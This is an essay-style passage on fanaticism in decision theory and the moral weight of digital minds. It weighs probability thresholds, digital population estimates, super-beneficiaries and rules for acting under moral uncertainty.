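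By the same method, someone who starts at 50% would end at about 30%, and someone who starts at 1% would end at about 0.4%. To end below 1 in 10,000, someone would have to start below about 1 in 4,300. The ratio would vary somewhat in the full model because the stances most favourable to machine consciousness have more influence on the average at low starting probabilities. If anything, this would raise the final figures.

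The median probability that the language models were conscious was 2% on a stance that emphasises resemblance to biological systems and 57% on one that emphasises cognitive complexity. Someone who gave the cognitive complexity stance a weight of only 1%, and thought consciousness was impossible in these systems on every other view, would still arrive at a probability of about 0.6%.

The model's results warrant caution. Its result for humans is only 85% because it leaves out what people know about their own consciousness from introspection. It also treats related indicators as separate evidence, so it may count the same evidence twice. The systems it assesses are old. Shiller and colleagues excluded the reasoning models that followed, and an August 2026 article in *The Economist* applied the same model with updated data and a new calibration.

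We can't put a precise probability on digital minds, but the evidence is too weak to bring that probability close to zero unless it started there. Long and colleagues likewise argue that some AI systems have a realistic possibility of being conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. They ask AI companies to prepare for that possibility, and their case does not depend on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

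### Sebo and Long's threshold

Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that even a far lower probability would be enough. They hold that we have a duty to give some consideration to any being that, given the evidence, has a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. They conclude that we should give those systems some consideration by then and start preparing now.

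Sebo and Long set the threshold at 1 in 1,000. Driving drunk is wrong even if it probably won't hurt anyone, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a particle accelerator would create a black hole and destroy the Earth would at least count against building it. They believe that the real threshold is much lower and that the real chance of AI consciousness by 2030 is much higher, but they chose 1 in 1,000 to avoid being accused of favouring their own conclusion. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sebo describes the standard less precisely, as a reasonable, non-negligible chance that a system matters.

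To support the factual premise, they list conditions that theorists have proposed as necessary for consciousness, such as a biological body, self-awareness, agency and a "global workspace" that makes information available throughout a system. For each condition, they multiply the probability that it is necessary by the probability that no AI system will meet it by 2030. This gives the chance that the condition rules out AI consciousness. The chance that none of the conditions does so is

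> (1 − n<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − n<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − n<sub>k</sub>u<sub>k</sub>),

where n is the probability that a condition is necessary and u the probability that it is unmet.

Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure that consciousness requires biology and certain that no AI system will meet this condition. She also thinks that each of six other conditions is 70% likely to be necessary and 70% likely to be unmet, and she gives a 70% chance that some unknown requirement rules out AI consciousness. The probability that none of these rules it out is 0.2 × 0.51<sup>6</sup> × 0.3, or about 0.001, which is still at the threshold.

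The formula treats the conditions as independent, which Sebo and Long admit is probably false. If meeting one condition made it harder to meet another, the true chance would be lower. They think it is at least as likely that meeting one makes it easier to meet another, since the human brain meets them all. Several of the conditions also come from competing theories, so giving each a 70% chance of being necessary is very generous to the sceptical side.

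One worry is that we might sacrifice people or animals for machines that feel nothing. Caring about AI systems might also conflict with controlling them, which could be necessary to protect humans. Sebo and Long reply that mistaking a conscious being for an object is usually worse than the reverse mistake, and that giving a being some consideration need not mean giving it full weight. If a system is 10% likely to matter, one could give its interests 10% of the weight they would have if it certainly mattered. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* (2025) objects that it is premature to devote important resources to the question while AI is causing other harms, such as bias and disinformation. One could accept this reasonable argument about priorities and still agree that the systems deserve some consideration.

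The threshold applies to acts as well as beings. Suppose a system has a 1 in 40 chance of mattering morally, and an act has a 1 in 40 chance of harming it if it does. The chance that the act harms a being that matters is 1 in 1,600, which is below the threshold. Sebo and Long accept that we might then ignore the effect, although we would still have to consider the system before deciding that. So even if machines are likely to matter, a given act isn't necessarily likely to matter to them.

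### The thresholds of Buffon and Monton

Sebo and Long use a probability threshold only to show that AI systems will pass it, whereas other writers use thresholds to decide which possibilities to ignore. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero however much is at stake, because maximising expected utility can make people very likely to end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

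*Summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, an account of work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, gives two historical proposals for the threshold: 1 in 10,000, from the naturalist Buffon, and 1 in 144,768, from the mathematician Condorcet. Monton considers the threshold "subjective within reason", so there is no single figure to compare with everyone's estimates. According to Sebo and Long, the proposals Monton catalogues range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 quadrillion (10<sup>−16</sup>).

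The estimates for digital minds are far above all of these thresholds. Buffon's is the highest, and the survey's estimates are 450 times as high for 2025 (4.5%) and 2,000 times as high for 2030 (20%). The forecasters' 15% for 2040 is 1,500 times as high, and even Sebo and Long's 1 in 1,000 is ten times as high. So someone who ignores every probability below Buffon's threshold has to take account of digital minds unless she has strong reasons to reject all of these estimates.

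She might try to get below Buffon's threshold by describing the possibilities more finely. If she divided the 40% chance of digital minds by 2040 equally among 20,000 mutually exclusive scenarios, each would have a probability of 1 in 50,000. But the same method would lead her to turn down good bets. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large N, which is clearly worth playing although every particular result is too improbable to count. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring improbable possibilities unavoidably depends on how one divides them up. Tail discounting avoids the problem, but it would not let her ignore a 40% chance.

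Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a different reason to ignore small probabilities. It argues that our evidence is usually too coarse for us to assign a definite probability to very improbable outcomes, and that this sometimes justifies rounding their probabilities down to zero. A lottery with 100 million tickets is an exception, since we know how many tickets there are. But we don't know whether a donation would change the probability of a future civilisation by 10<sup>−12</sup> or 10<sup>−20</sup>, or even whether it would raise or lower it. This argument is much weaker against an estimate of 20%, or even 1%. Such estimates are also uncertain, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 or more to fall below Buffon's threshold.

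### Estimates of digital populations

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* uses two methods to estimate how many digital minds there could be in the coming decades. One predicts how widely people will adopt digital minds for various uses. The other projects the number and efficiency of AI chips, regardless of what people use them for. Both methods count AI systems with observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence. These systems are only candidates for moral concern, so estimating how many matter morally also requires multiplying by the probability that a candidate does.

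Estimates of how many digital minds could exist in the distant future start from the energy supply. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, assumes that a digital mind uses about as much power as a human brain and that 1% of the available sunlight goes to running such minds. He uses these assumptions to calculate how many lives there could be per century, then multiplies by the number of centuries civilisation might last.

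| Extent of civilisation | Digital lives per century | Centuries | Total digital lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Solar System | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Milky Way | 10<sup>34</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>45</sup> |
| Every galaxy we could affect | 10<sup>44</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>54</sup> |

Newberry describes his report as a working draft that probably contains errors, and it does contain some. For example, he says that a brain uses about 20 watts, but he divides by 12 to get his figure for Earth. His table also gives a civilisation spread over many galaxies a tenth of the lifespan of one confined to the Milky Way, although he argues that the two would last about equally long. Mistakes of this size hardly matter when the totals differ by factors of a billion or more.

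Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives higher totals. According to Newberry, Bostrom estimates that known physical limits would allow at least 10<sup>35</sup> biological human lives, or at least 10<sup>58</sup> lives if some are digital. The biological figure assumes only a billion lives per century around each star, fewer than Earth supports now. The digital figure assumes that all the minds are emulations of human brains, though other designs might use less energy.

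Bostrom's figures describe how many lives there could be, and Newberry's digital totals also apply only if civilisation expands that far and devotes the energy to digital minds. To support giving this some credence, Newberry cites surveys in which most AI experts expected machines to match human abilities eventually, though he admits that such machines might not be persons. Caviola and Saad's 73% is more direct evidence that digital minds will exist, but it doesn't cover whether they will fill a galaxy.

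Newberry also considers a sceptic who is sure that humanity will never leave the Solar System, gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance to settling it fully, and expects digital minds to get just a trillionth of humanity's resources. He reports that she should still expect 10<sup>28</sup> future lives, but this is hard to reproduce from his figures. He estimates that a settled Solar System would support 10<sup>27</sup> biological lives, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of settlement gives an expected 10<sup>23</sup>. He also assumes that digital lives are a billion times as efficient as biological ones, so with a trillionth of the resources they would add only a thousandth as many lives, or 10<sup>20</sup>. The donor's calculation uses the same population, but this figure already accounts for the sceptic's doubts about settlement, so she should not multiply it by those doubts again.

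### Which probabilities are tiny?

Probability estimates of several per cent and populations of 10<sup>54</sup> apply to different cases, so combining them would be a mistake. The table separates doubts about existence, moral standing and influence in three cases: today's AI systems, digital minds that might arrive this century, and a cosmic population that would exist only because of one donor.

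| | Will the minds exist? | Would they matter? | Can one's act affect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's AI systems | They already do | Perhaps a few per cent likely | Often certain for developers |
| Digital minds this century | About 65% likely by 2100 | Likely, if experience is enough | Plausible for governments and large companies, very unlikely for one donor |
| A cosmic population that depends on one donor | Almost certainly not | Uncertain | Only with a tiny probability |

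The main doubt about today's systems is whether they have moral standing. A company's decisions about how to train or run a system certainly affect it, so the chance of harming a being that matters could be nearly as high as the chance that the system matters. At 8%, or even 0.4%, this is an ordinary risk. Calling it tiny would require a much lower starting probability than Shiller and colleagues use, or a reason to think the company's decision would be harmless even if the system were conscious.

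It is not especially improbable that digital minds will exist this century or that they will have moral standing. The survey counts only systems with subjective experience and a roughly human capacity for welfare, so the remaining moral doubt is whether such experience is enough to matter. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* argues for working on the problem by citing a "real chance" that society will make a serious mistake and the number of digital minds there could be. There may also be reasons to prepare that do not depend on the minds' welfare. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* points out that many people may come to believe they have close relationships with digital minds, which could relieve loneliness or draw them into harmful illusions.

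The chance that a donor influences how digital minds are treated can be small. Suppose that a billion-dollar programme has a 1% chance of securing decent treatment for early digital minds, and that each dollar contributes equally. A $2,000 donation then has a 1 in 50 million chance of changing the outcome. This is far below Buffon's threshold, but decent treatment may already be fairly likely without the donation, and if so, even a tail discounter would count the small change in its probability.

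The same distinction applies to cosmic populations. In the summary of her work, Kosonen suggests that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of human extinction by at least 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. If each dollar had the same effect, a $2,000 donation would reduce the risk by 1 in 50 billion. Suppose also that a surviving humanity would have a 1% chance of filling the galaxy with digital minds, and that those minds would have a 10% chance of mattering. The donation would then raise the probability of a vast population that matters by 1 in 50 trillion. But if humanity is likely to survive anyway, such a population already has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, ten times Buffon's threshold, so a donor who ignores very improbable outcomes could still care about this one.

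Dyson's Wager is different because the blissful minds will not exist unless the donor pays for the research. The total probability of the outcome is therefore tiny, and anyone who ignores very improbable outcomes will ignore it. In the original version, the probability is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, which is below every threshold in Monton's catalogue by a factor of at least 10<sup>84</sup>. Here the argument needs fanaticism, or at least a willingness to act on odds that almost everyone who sets a threshold would dismiss.

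Doubt about machine consciousness explains little of why the probability is so small. In the donor's calculation, the chance of creating minds that matter was 10<sup>−18</sup>, and doubt about whether digital minds would matter morally accounted for a factor of only 1,000. If scientists and philosophers proved that they would matter, the chance would still be only 10<sup>−15</sup>.

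## Would small chances of vast digital populations outweigh human interests?

The definition of fanaticism doesn't require the certain good to be modest, although the standard examples weigh a long shot against something like saving one person from malaria. Beckstead and Thomas define recklessness to cover any certain payoff, "no matter how good", so the good one gives up could be the lives of everyone on Earth.

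### How swamping works

Suppose one option will certainly save all 8 billion people alive today, while the other has a small probability p of creating a large number of happy digital minds. Saving 8 billion people has finite value, so fanaticism implies that a probability p of some finite value V is better. Under totalism, some finite number of happy digital lives has value V. If the second option could create that many, it is better than saving everyone alive today. The same would be true if the first option saved any larger finite number of people, because a sufficiently large finite number of digital minds would outweigh them too.

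In the earlier example, with odds of 10<sup>−18</sup>, a donor who maximized expected value needed 10<sup>20</sup> digital minds to match one human life. She would need about 8 × 10<sup>29</sup> to match everyone alive, which is slightly below Newberry's rough estimate for a settled Solar System.

Swamping occurs when the possible size of one consideration is so large that, despite its small probability, it settles a comparison whatever else is at stake. With 10<sup>54</sup> minds at stake, Newberry's largest figure, the same long shot would be worth 10<sup>34</sup> human lives. The donor would then rank her options the same way whether choosing the long shot meant failing to save one person or 8 billion.

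So in principle, any number of human lives could be outweighed. In practice, the universe may be too small for this to happen at very long odds. Even if each of 10<sup>54</sup> digital lives were worth a whole human life, a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of creating them would be worth only 10<sup>−46</sup> of one life. A donor who was sure that no larger population was possible would buy the bednets. But if she gave some credence to physics that allowed far larger populations, she would have to include those populations in the calculation, and they might dominate it.

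### Large numbers at ordinary probabilities

Digital minds could also outweigh humans when the probabilities are not small. Suppose a government's decision has a 20% chance of determining whether a trillion digital minds have good lives, each worth as much as a human life. The expected value at stake is 200 billion human lives, 25 times the present human population.

One can test whether fanaticism is responsible for a conclusion by raising the probability to 1 and asking whether the interests of a trillion digital minds, all certain to benefit, would outweigh those of 8 billion people. Someone who says yes is adding up benefits across individuals, and lowering the probability to 20% makes little difference. If someone says no, she must object to the adding up or to how much each mind counts. Rejecting fanaticism won't protect the people she is worried about, because neither objection depends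 on the probability being tiny.

Shulman and Bostrom focus mainly on conflicts of this ordinary kind. They use "super-beneficiary" in place of the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains so much from what others give up that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. They think some digital minds could fit that description.

One reason is that digital minds may need few resources. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life for the same energy. Digital minds would also not need protection from bad weather, pollution or disease, and virtual housing and travel would cost much less than the real things.

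Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than humans. Boredom and tolerance reduce human enjoyment of anything repeated, but designers could leave these out of a digital mind. They might also make its pleasures more intense. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, whereas no single meal or mating matters that much. A designer wouldn't have to copy this imbalance.

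Human-sized minds may not be the most efficient way to produce welfare. If welfare grows more slowly than cost as minds get larger, running many tiny minds produces the most welfare for a given budget; if it grows faster, running a few giant ones does. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only if welfare happened to switch from growing faster than cost to growing more slowly near our own size, which Shulman and Bostrom consider a suspicious coincidence.

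These arguments concern more than one kind of outweighing. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals, but then cite how fast digital minds can multiply. Fast copying lets a group outweigh humanity even if no member gains more than a human would. The objection is fair but does little to protect human interests, because a large enough population of digital minds with ordinary lives would still swamp those interests.

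A basic income shows how humans could lose out to digital minds that are both numerous and cheap to sustain. Suppose a state taxes the wealth that AI produces and gives every resident an equal payment. If digital minds can copy themselves quickly and have the same claim to the payment as humans, each payment could fall below what a human needs to survive while still being enough for a digital mind. If the state instead spent the money wherever it would do the most good, it might buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Humans lose in both cases, even though neither policy involves betting on an improbable outcome.

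### Digital suffering and negative recklessness

Digital minds could also suffer in enormous numbers. If someone made a million copies of a miserable mind and ran each for ten years at a thousand times human speed, the copies would together experience 10 billion years of misery. This is more than everyone alive experiences in a year. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds' suffering might also be worse than any that humans know. People might not notice it, because there is no agreed theory of consciousness to check a machine's feelings against, and its behaviour could be misleading.

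According to negative recklessness, no finite amount of certain suffering is too much to accept to avoid a tiny chance of something bad enough. By expected value, for example, a year of misery for each of the 8 billion people alive would be better than a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance of more than 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> years of equally bad digital suffering.

A negatively reckless person might therefore ask people to give up a great deal to make digital suffering slightly less likely. If the only way to remove the risk were to stop building advanced computers, she might have to recommend stopping, no matter what medical treatments or other benefits people would lose.

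The usual ways of avoiding this look less plausible for bad outcomes than for good ones. Suppose that there is a limit to how bad things can get, and that 10<sup>10</sup> years of misery comes very close to it. Someone is offered a choice of two bets on a fair coin. The first gives her 10<sup>10</sup> years of misery for heads and an hour of happiness for tails. The second gives her 10<sup>80</sup> years of misery for heads and an hour and one second of happiness for tails. On this view, the additional misery counts for almost nothing, so she should choose the second bet to get the extra second of happiness. This example mirrors the one that Beckstead and Thomas use against positive timidity, and they find the extreme risk seeking that negative timidity involves especially implausible.

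Someone who is reckless about both happiness and suffering also needs to know whether the expected good outweighs the expected harm. Suppose a research project raises the probability of 10<sup>20</sup> good digital lives by 10<sup>−15</sup>, and each is worth 0.01 of a human life. The expected benefit is equivalent to 1,000 human lives. If the project also raises the probability of 10<sup>20</sup> bad lives by 10<sup>−16</sup>, and each is as bad as 0.2 of a human life is good, the expected harm is equivalent to the loss of 2,000 human lives. A reckless donor should then pay to stop the research. If the bad lives were only a quarter as bad, she should fund it. The human interests at stake are outweighed either way, but whether she should fund the research or stop it depends on numbers that nobody can estimate well.

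### What would be left for humans?

A person who maximizes expected value doesn't necessarily spend everything on digital minds, because the best opportunities to help humans may be cheap. Suppose a fund can save its first human life for $2,000, and the price of saving another rises by $1 for every $500 it spends on saving lives. Research on digital minds produces the expected equivalent of one human life for every $10,000, however much the fund spends on it. The fund should save people until the next life costs $10,000, which happens after it has spent $4 million. With a budget of $10 million, it would spend 40% on saving people and 60% on the research.

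The protection is limited. With a budget of $100 million, the fund would still spend only $4 million on people. If the research produced the equivalent of a life for every $1,000, the fund would spend nothing on people, because even its first $2,000 would do more good if spent on the research. A donor with only $2,000 also gives too little to raise the price of saving a life, so she will normally give all of it either to saving people or to the research.

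Humans get more if spending on humans and spending on digital minds both have diminishing returns. Suppose the value of spending h dollars on humans is a × ln(h), and the expected value of spending d dollars on digital minds is b × ln(d). The best split gives humans a share of a/(a + b), whatever the size of the budget. If b is 9,999 times a, humans get 0.01%. Diminishing returns are plausible for research, because the most promising projects usually come first, but less plausible for the welfare of existing digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom note that a population that keeps copying itself could have a practically unlimited need for transfers.

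Shulman and Bostrom reach the same 0.01% figure with a different argument. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and a compromise that gives humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. For a total utilitarian, the compromise is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think ordinary humans might consider the compromise at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could create so much wealth. For example, if the economy grew to a million times its present size, 0.01% of it would be 100 times what humanity has now.

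A strict maximizer would still prefer to give the super-beneficiaries everything. If the future could contain 10<sup>54</sup> lives, even 0.01% of it is 10<sup>50</sup> lives, more than the number of people who have ever lived. But bargaining can give her a reason to share. Suppose that refusing to compromise would lead to a struggle that each side had an even chance of winning outright. Both sides would do better by agreeing in advance, because a utilitarian could then expect 99.99% of the best outcome instead of 50%, and the humans could expect 90% instead of about 50%.

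The agreement would be difficult to keep once digital minds are more numerous and more capable. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who have good lives and want to uphold it. They also think limits on copying need not be discriminatory, since societies would probably restrict human reproduction too if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Designing minds to consent to an arrangement that favours us is less clearly acceptable, since many people would object to shaping children's preferences by genetic engineering.

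None of this helps the person at risk of malaria in Dyson's Wager, because there are no digital minds for the donor to bargain with or fear. The donor could still reserve some money for humans as a hedge against moral error.

### Why rejecting fanaticism may not be enough

Someone who rejects fanaticism will still accept some of these long shots if she gives any credence to a reckless theory and applies expected utility theory to moral uncertainty, as Beckstead and Thomas show with Harsanyi's theorem. Her utility function must then be a weighted sum, and the reason is easiest to see with two theories.

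If both theories assign two prospects the same expected utility, the Pareto assumption (that she should not go against the theories where they all agree) requires her to be indifferent between them. Her own utility for a prospect therefore depends only on the two expected utilities that the theories assign to it. If she tosses a coin to decide between two prospects, each theory's expected utility for the toss is the average of its expected utilities for the prospects. The same must be true of her own expected utilities, because she also maximizes expected utility. Only a weighted sum of the theories' expected utilities preserves averages in this way, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect her choices. Both weights are positive because the Pareto assumption also requires her to prefer a prospect that is better according to one theory and equally good according to the other.

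For example, suppose she gives a weight of 0.999999 to a theory on which no outcome can be worth more than 100 units and digital minds count for nothing. She gives the remaining weight of one in a million to totalism, which values each digital life at 1 unit and has no upper limit. She can either help humans, which both theories value at 100 units, or create N happy digital minds. The totals are:

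> Helping humans: (0.999999 × 100) + (0.000001 × 100) = 100
>
> Creating digital minds: (0.999999 × 0) + (0.000001 × N) = N/1,000,000

Creating digital minds is better when N exceeds 10<sup>8</sup>. Although the capped theory has nearly all the weight, it can contribute at most 100 units, while totalism's contribution has no limit. If the minds had only a 10<sup>−18</sup> probability of existing, more than 10<sup>26</sup> of them would still be enough.

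The theorem requires only that the weights be positive, so they don't have to match a person's credences. Someone with a credence of one in a million in totalism could give it a weight of 10<sup>−30</sup>. For digital lives to outweigh the human interests, she would then need more than 10<sup>32</sup> of them for certain, or more than 10<sup>50</sup> with a probability of 10<sup>−18</sup>. She is reckless in either case, but whether she ever favours digital minds over humans depends on the weights she chooses and how many minds there could be.

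The Pareto assumption is also less plausible when moral and factual uncertainty are connected, as Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge. Suppose a machine will create a trillion digital minds only if wise philosophers of the future conclude that totalism is false. If the donor thinks this is fairly likely, a totalist calculation that uses her overall probabilities will favour building the machine. But if the philosophers' conclusion is good evidence about morality, the machine will probably create no minds if totalism is true, so she shouldn't automatically accept the totalist ranking. This objection doesn't apply to most digital long shots, since whether positronium research succeeds, for example, has no obvious connection with whether totalism is true.

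### Limiting the influence of extreme theories

An opponent of fanaticism can still weigh moral theories against one another but limit how much any outcome can count. Baker considers a version that measures the strength of the moral reasons according to each theory, then converts the results into utilities with an upper limit. In his example, an agent has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one. The moderate theory values her two options at 10 and 5, while the fanatical theory values them at 5 and 1,000,000. Without a limit, the second option has the higher expected value, by about 15 to 10. If utility can't exceed 100, the first option wins by about 10 to 5.

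The limit can also shrink differences that ought to matter. Baker describes an agent with 49% credence in a theory on which one option is worth 100,000 and 51% in a theory on which the other is worth 10,000. Each option is worth nothing according to the rival theory. The first option seems better, because the theories are almost equally likely and its potential value is ten times greater. But both values are so close to the limit that they convert to almost the same utility, so the rule favors the second option, whose theory is slightly more likely. An agent who takes uncertainty seriously should also doubt whether this rule is correct. If she gives some credence to a rule without the limit and weighs the two rules by what is at stake, the fanatical theory could dominate again.

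Normalization removes differences in stakes between theories before the calculation begins. In their work on moral uncertainty, William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord develop a method that rescales each theory's values to have the same variance across the available options. With only two options, a theory that values them at 100 and 10<sup>50</sup> then has no more influence than one that values them at 100 and zero. In the example with the capped theory, the calculation favors humans by 0.999999 to 0.000001, however many digital minds are at stake.

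Baker objects that normalization makes decisions under moral uncertainty completely insensitive to the stakes. He imagines someone who has equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a light-hearted religion that advises people to take it easy. She should presumably give most of her time and money to the poor, because giving matters so much if Singer is right and her leisure matters so little if Dudeism is right. But normalization gives the two views equal influence. Similarly, a donor might think it 40% likely that digital minds matter as much as we do. Under normalization, that possibility would influence her decision no more if a trillion digital minds faced torture than if one faced mild boredom.

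Normalization can also make the ranking of two options depend on whether a third is available. Suppose a donor has 60% credence in totalism and 40% in a theory that counts only humans. She can save some people or help a billion digital minds. If these are her only options, she should help the digital minds. If she could also help 10<sup>18</sup> digital minds, that would be her best option, but she should then rank saving the people above helping the billion. Rescaling the totalist values to include the larger option makes the difference between helping a billion digital minds and helping none almost disappear.

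### Ignoring theories with little credence

Other rules avoid the problem by disregarding some theories. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* defines a rule as k-fanatical if, whatever theories one starts with, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that dictate the ranking. It proves that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical for every k between zero and one half.

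It then examines two less sensitive rules. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest valuations of each option, up to a chosen share of credence at each end, and averages the rest. A trim of 10% prevents theories with a total credence of 10% or less from dominating in this way, but not theories with more. The other rule chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted median valuation and is not fanatical at any level below one half. Both rules violate the Pareto assumption, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to them.

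So does My Favourite Theory. Suppose the donor's favourite theory is a form of utilitarianism that ranks two outcomes as equally good, but she also has some credence in egalitarianism, which favours the outcome with less inequality. She must be indifferent between the two, even though one of her theories favours that outcome and none opposes it.

The table compares these rules for a donor choosing between a modest benefit to humans and a vast number of digital lives. She puts her remaining credence in a single theory that counts only humans.

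| Credence in theories that count digital lives without limit | Expected choiceworthiness | Mean with 10% trim | Median | My Favourite Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Digital minds | Humans | Humans | Humans |
| 11% in one theory | Digital minds | Digital minds | Humans | Humans |
| 60% split equally among three theories | Digital minds | Digital minds | Digital minds | Humans |
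| 60% in one theory | Digital minds | Digital minds | Digital minds | Digital minds |

Every rule except expected choiceworthiness allows the donor to ignore a one in a million credence in totalism, but each has a threshold at which a small change in credence abruptly changes the verdict. Under the trimmed mean, raising her credence in the uncapped theory from 10% to 11% takes digital lives from having no weight to determining her choice. The median's threshold is 50%. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* concedes that ignoring all other theories once one has more than half of the credence may seem a serious drawback, and favours moderate trimming. My Favourite Theory also depends on whether she counts similar theories as one or several. In the third row, she thinks it more likely than not that digital lives count without limit, but she ignores them because three slightly different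 theories share that credence.

These rules protect humans from theories that the donor thinks are improbable, but not from a theory she believes if it lets improbable outcomes outweigh human interests. If she has 60% credence in totalism combined with expected value theory, she should take a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance of creating a large enough number of digital minds under both My Favourite Theory and the median.

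### Can we compare theories at all?

The calculation with the capped theory assumed that a unit of value on one theory equals a unit on the other. Many philosophers doubt that such comparisons make sense. For example, it is unclear how many digital lives matter as much according to totalism as keeping a promise does according to Kant.

If there is no answer, the donor can't calculate expected choiceworthiness, and the figure of 10<sup>8</sup> digital lives is meaningless. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that their argument doesn't require comparisons between theories. If she satisfies their assumptions, her preferences give totalism some positive weight, whether or not a correct weight exists, and any positive weight makes her reckless about digital lives. Doubts about comparison therefore make it unclear how many digital minds would outweigh human interests, but they don't rule out that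 some number would.

If theories can be compared, the number of them becomes a problem. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose an account on which each theory has amplified versions, which agree with it about every choice but hold that everything matters a thousand or a trillion times as much. Baker argues that we can't know that all the extreme versions are false, because they fit and explain our moral intuitions just as well as the original does.

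Amplification can strengthen the case for helping humans as well as digital minds. Suppose the donor also gives a credence of one in a million to a version of the capped theory on which everything matters a trillion times as much. On that version, helping humans is worth 10<sup>14</sup> units, which adds 10<sup>8</sup> units to its expected choiceworthiness. The number of digital minds needed to outweigh the humans rises from 10<sup>8</sup> to about 10<sup>14</sup>. An amplified version of totalism would lower that number again. The comparison now depends on her credences in theories that could not be distinguished by any moral argument, so even someone who accepts the rule has little reason to trust its implications for digital minds.

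The donor might instead deny that there is any rule for acting under moral uncertainty. Normative externalists, such as the philosopher Brian Weatherson, hold that what she should do depends on which moral theory is true, and that giving a false theory some credence doesn't make it relevant. If totalism is false, she can therefore ignore it. But if totalism is true and she should maximize expected value, the digital long shot may be the better option, however confident she is that it isn't.

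A moral parliament is a less drastic alternative. Baker describes it as an imaginary assembly in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates debate and bargain over what to do. If the donor has 1% credence in totalism, ten of 1,000 delegates would represent it. They couldn't redirect all of her $2,000 by pointing to the size of the digital population, but they might obtain $20 for positronium research in exchange for their votes on something else.

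## Would a fanatic put other long shots ahead of digital minds?

Fanaticism doesn't inherently favor digital minds over other long shots. A donor who gives up the bednets for a tiny chance of an enormous digital population must also consider other long shots whose possible payoffs are also enormous, or even infinite.

### Infinity obsession

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "infinity-obsessed" if it ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above the certainty of any finite payoff. Beckstead (2013) called this view "fanaticism" in his doctoral thesis. Recklessness leads to it by the same argument that extended Dyson's Wager to an infinite prize. If recklessness is true, then for any probability above zero, a chance of some finite prize at that probability is better than the certain payoff. An infinite prize at the same probability is better still, by dominance, so by transitivity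 it is also better than the certain payoff. Even a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of infinitely many happy lives is therefore better than the certainty of 10<sup>54</sup> happy digital lives, Newberry's largest population.

In practice, most options have some chance of an infinite payoff, so Beckstead and Thomas also derive a generalized form of infinity obsession. Suppose one option has a 0.300001 probability of an infinite payoff and otherwise yields nothing. Another has a 0.3 probability of the same payoff and otherwise yields a galaxy full of happy digital minds. Generalized infinity obsession ranks the first option higher.

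To see why, suppose the first option yields the infinite payoff whenever the second does, so that the two are equally good in those cases. In the remaining cases, the second option yields the finite galaxy for certain, while the first still has about a 1 in 700,000 chance of the infinite payoff, which makes the first better by infinity obsession. An option that is equally good in some cases and better in all the others is better overall, so the galaxy makes no difference to the ranking.

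One might object that any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so all options with some chance of an infinite payoff are equally good. The donor could then buy the bednets, since a child who survives malaria might conceivably help bring about an infinite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas reply that treating these options as equally good conflicts with dominance. If one option yields an infinite payoff whenever another does, and also in some cases where the other yields only a finite one, it is hard to deny that the first option is better.

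Ruling out infinite payoffs would not help either. By similar reasoning, a reckless person will probably prefer any chance of playing a generalized St Petersburg gamble to any guaranteed finite payoff, even though every prize in the gamble is finite.

### Infinite research vs. utopia

Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the practical danger with a case they call "Infinite research vs. utopia". Our descendants have reached the limits of technology. They are very confident, but not certain, that nobody can achieve an infinite payoff, and they are right. They can spend their vast resources on building an extremely good but finite utopia, or on looking for a way to achieve an infinite one.

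If they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research. Each failure makes them more confident that the search is hopeless, but they have no reason to stop until they are completely certain, which may never happen. The utopia they give up could consist entirely of happy digital minds.

A fanatic would therefore rank any chance of an infinite payoff above finite digital populations. Digital minds could still come first if there could be infinitely many of them, as in the original version of Dyson's Wager, but their number would no longer be an advantage because the alternatives also offer infinite payoffs. The donor would have to compare the chance that her money leads to endless computation with the chance that it saves a soul for eternity or helps someone create new universes. On the generalized view, if the infinite payoffs are equally good, she should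 choose the project that most increases the probability of getting one.

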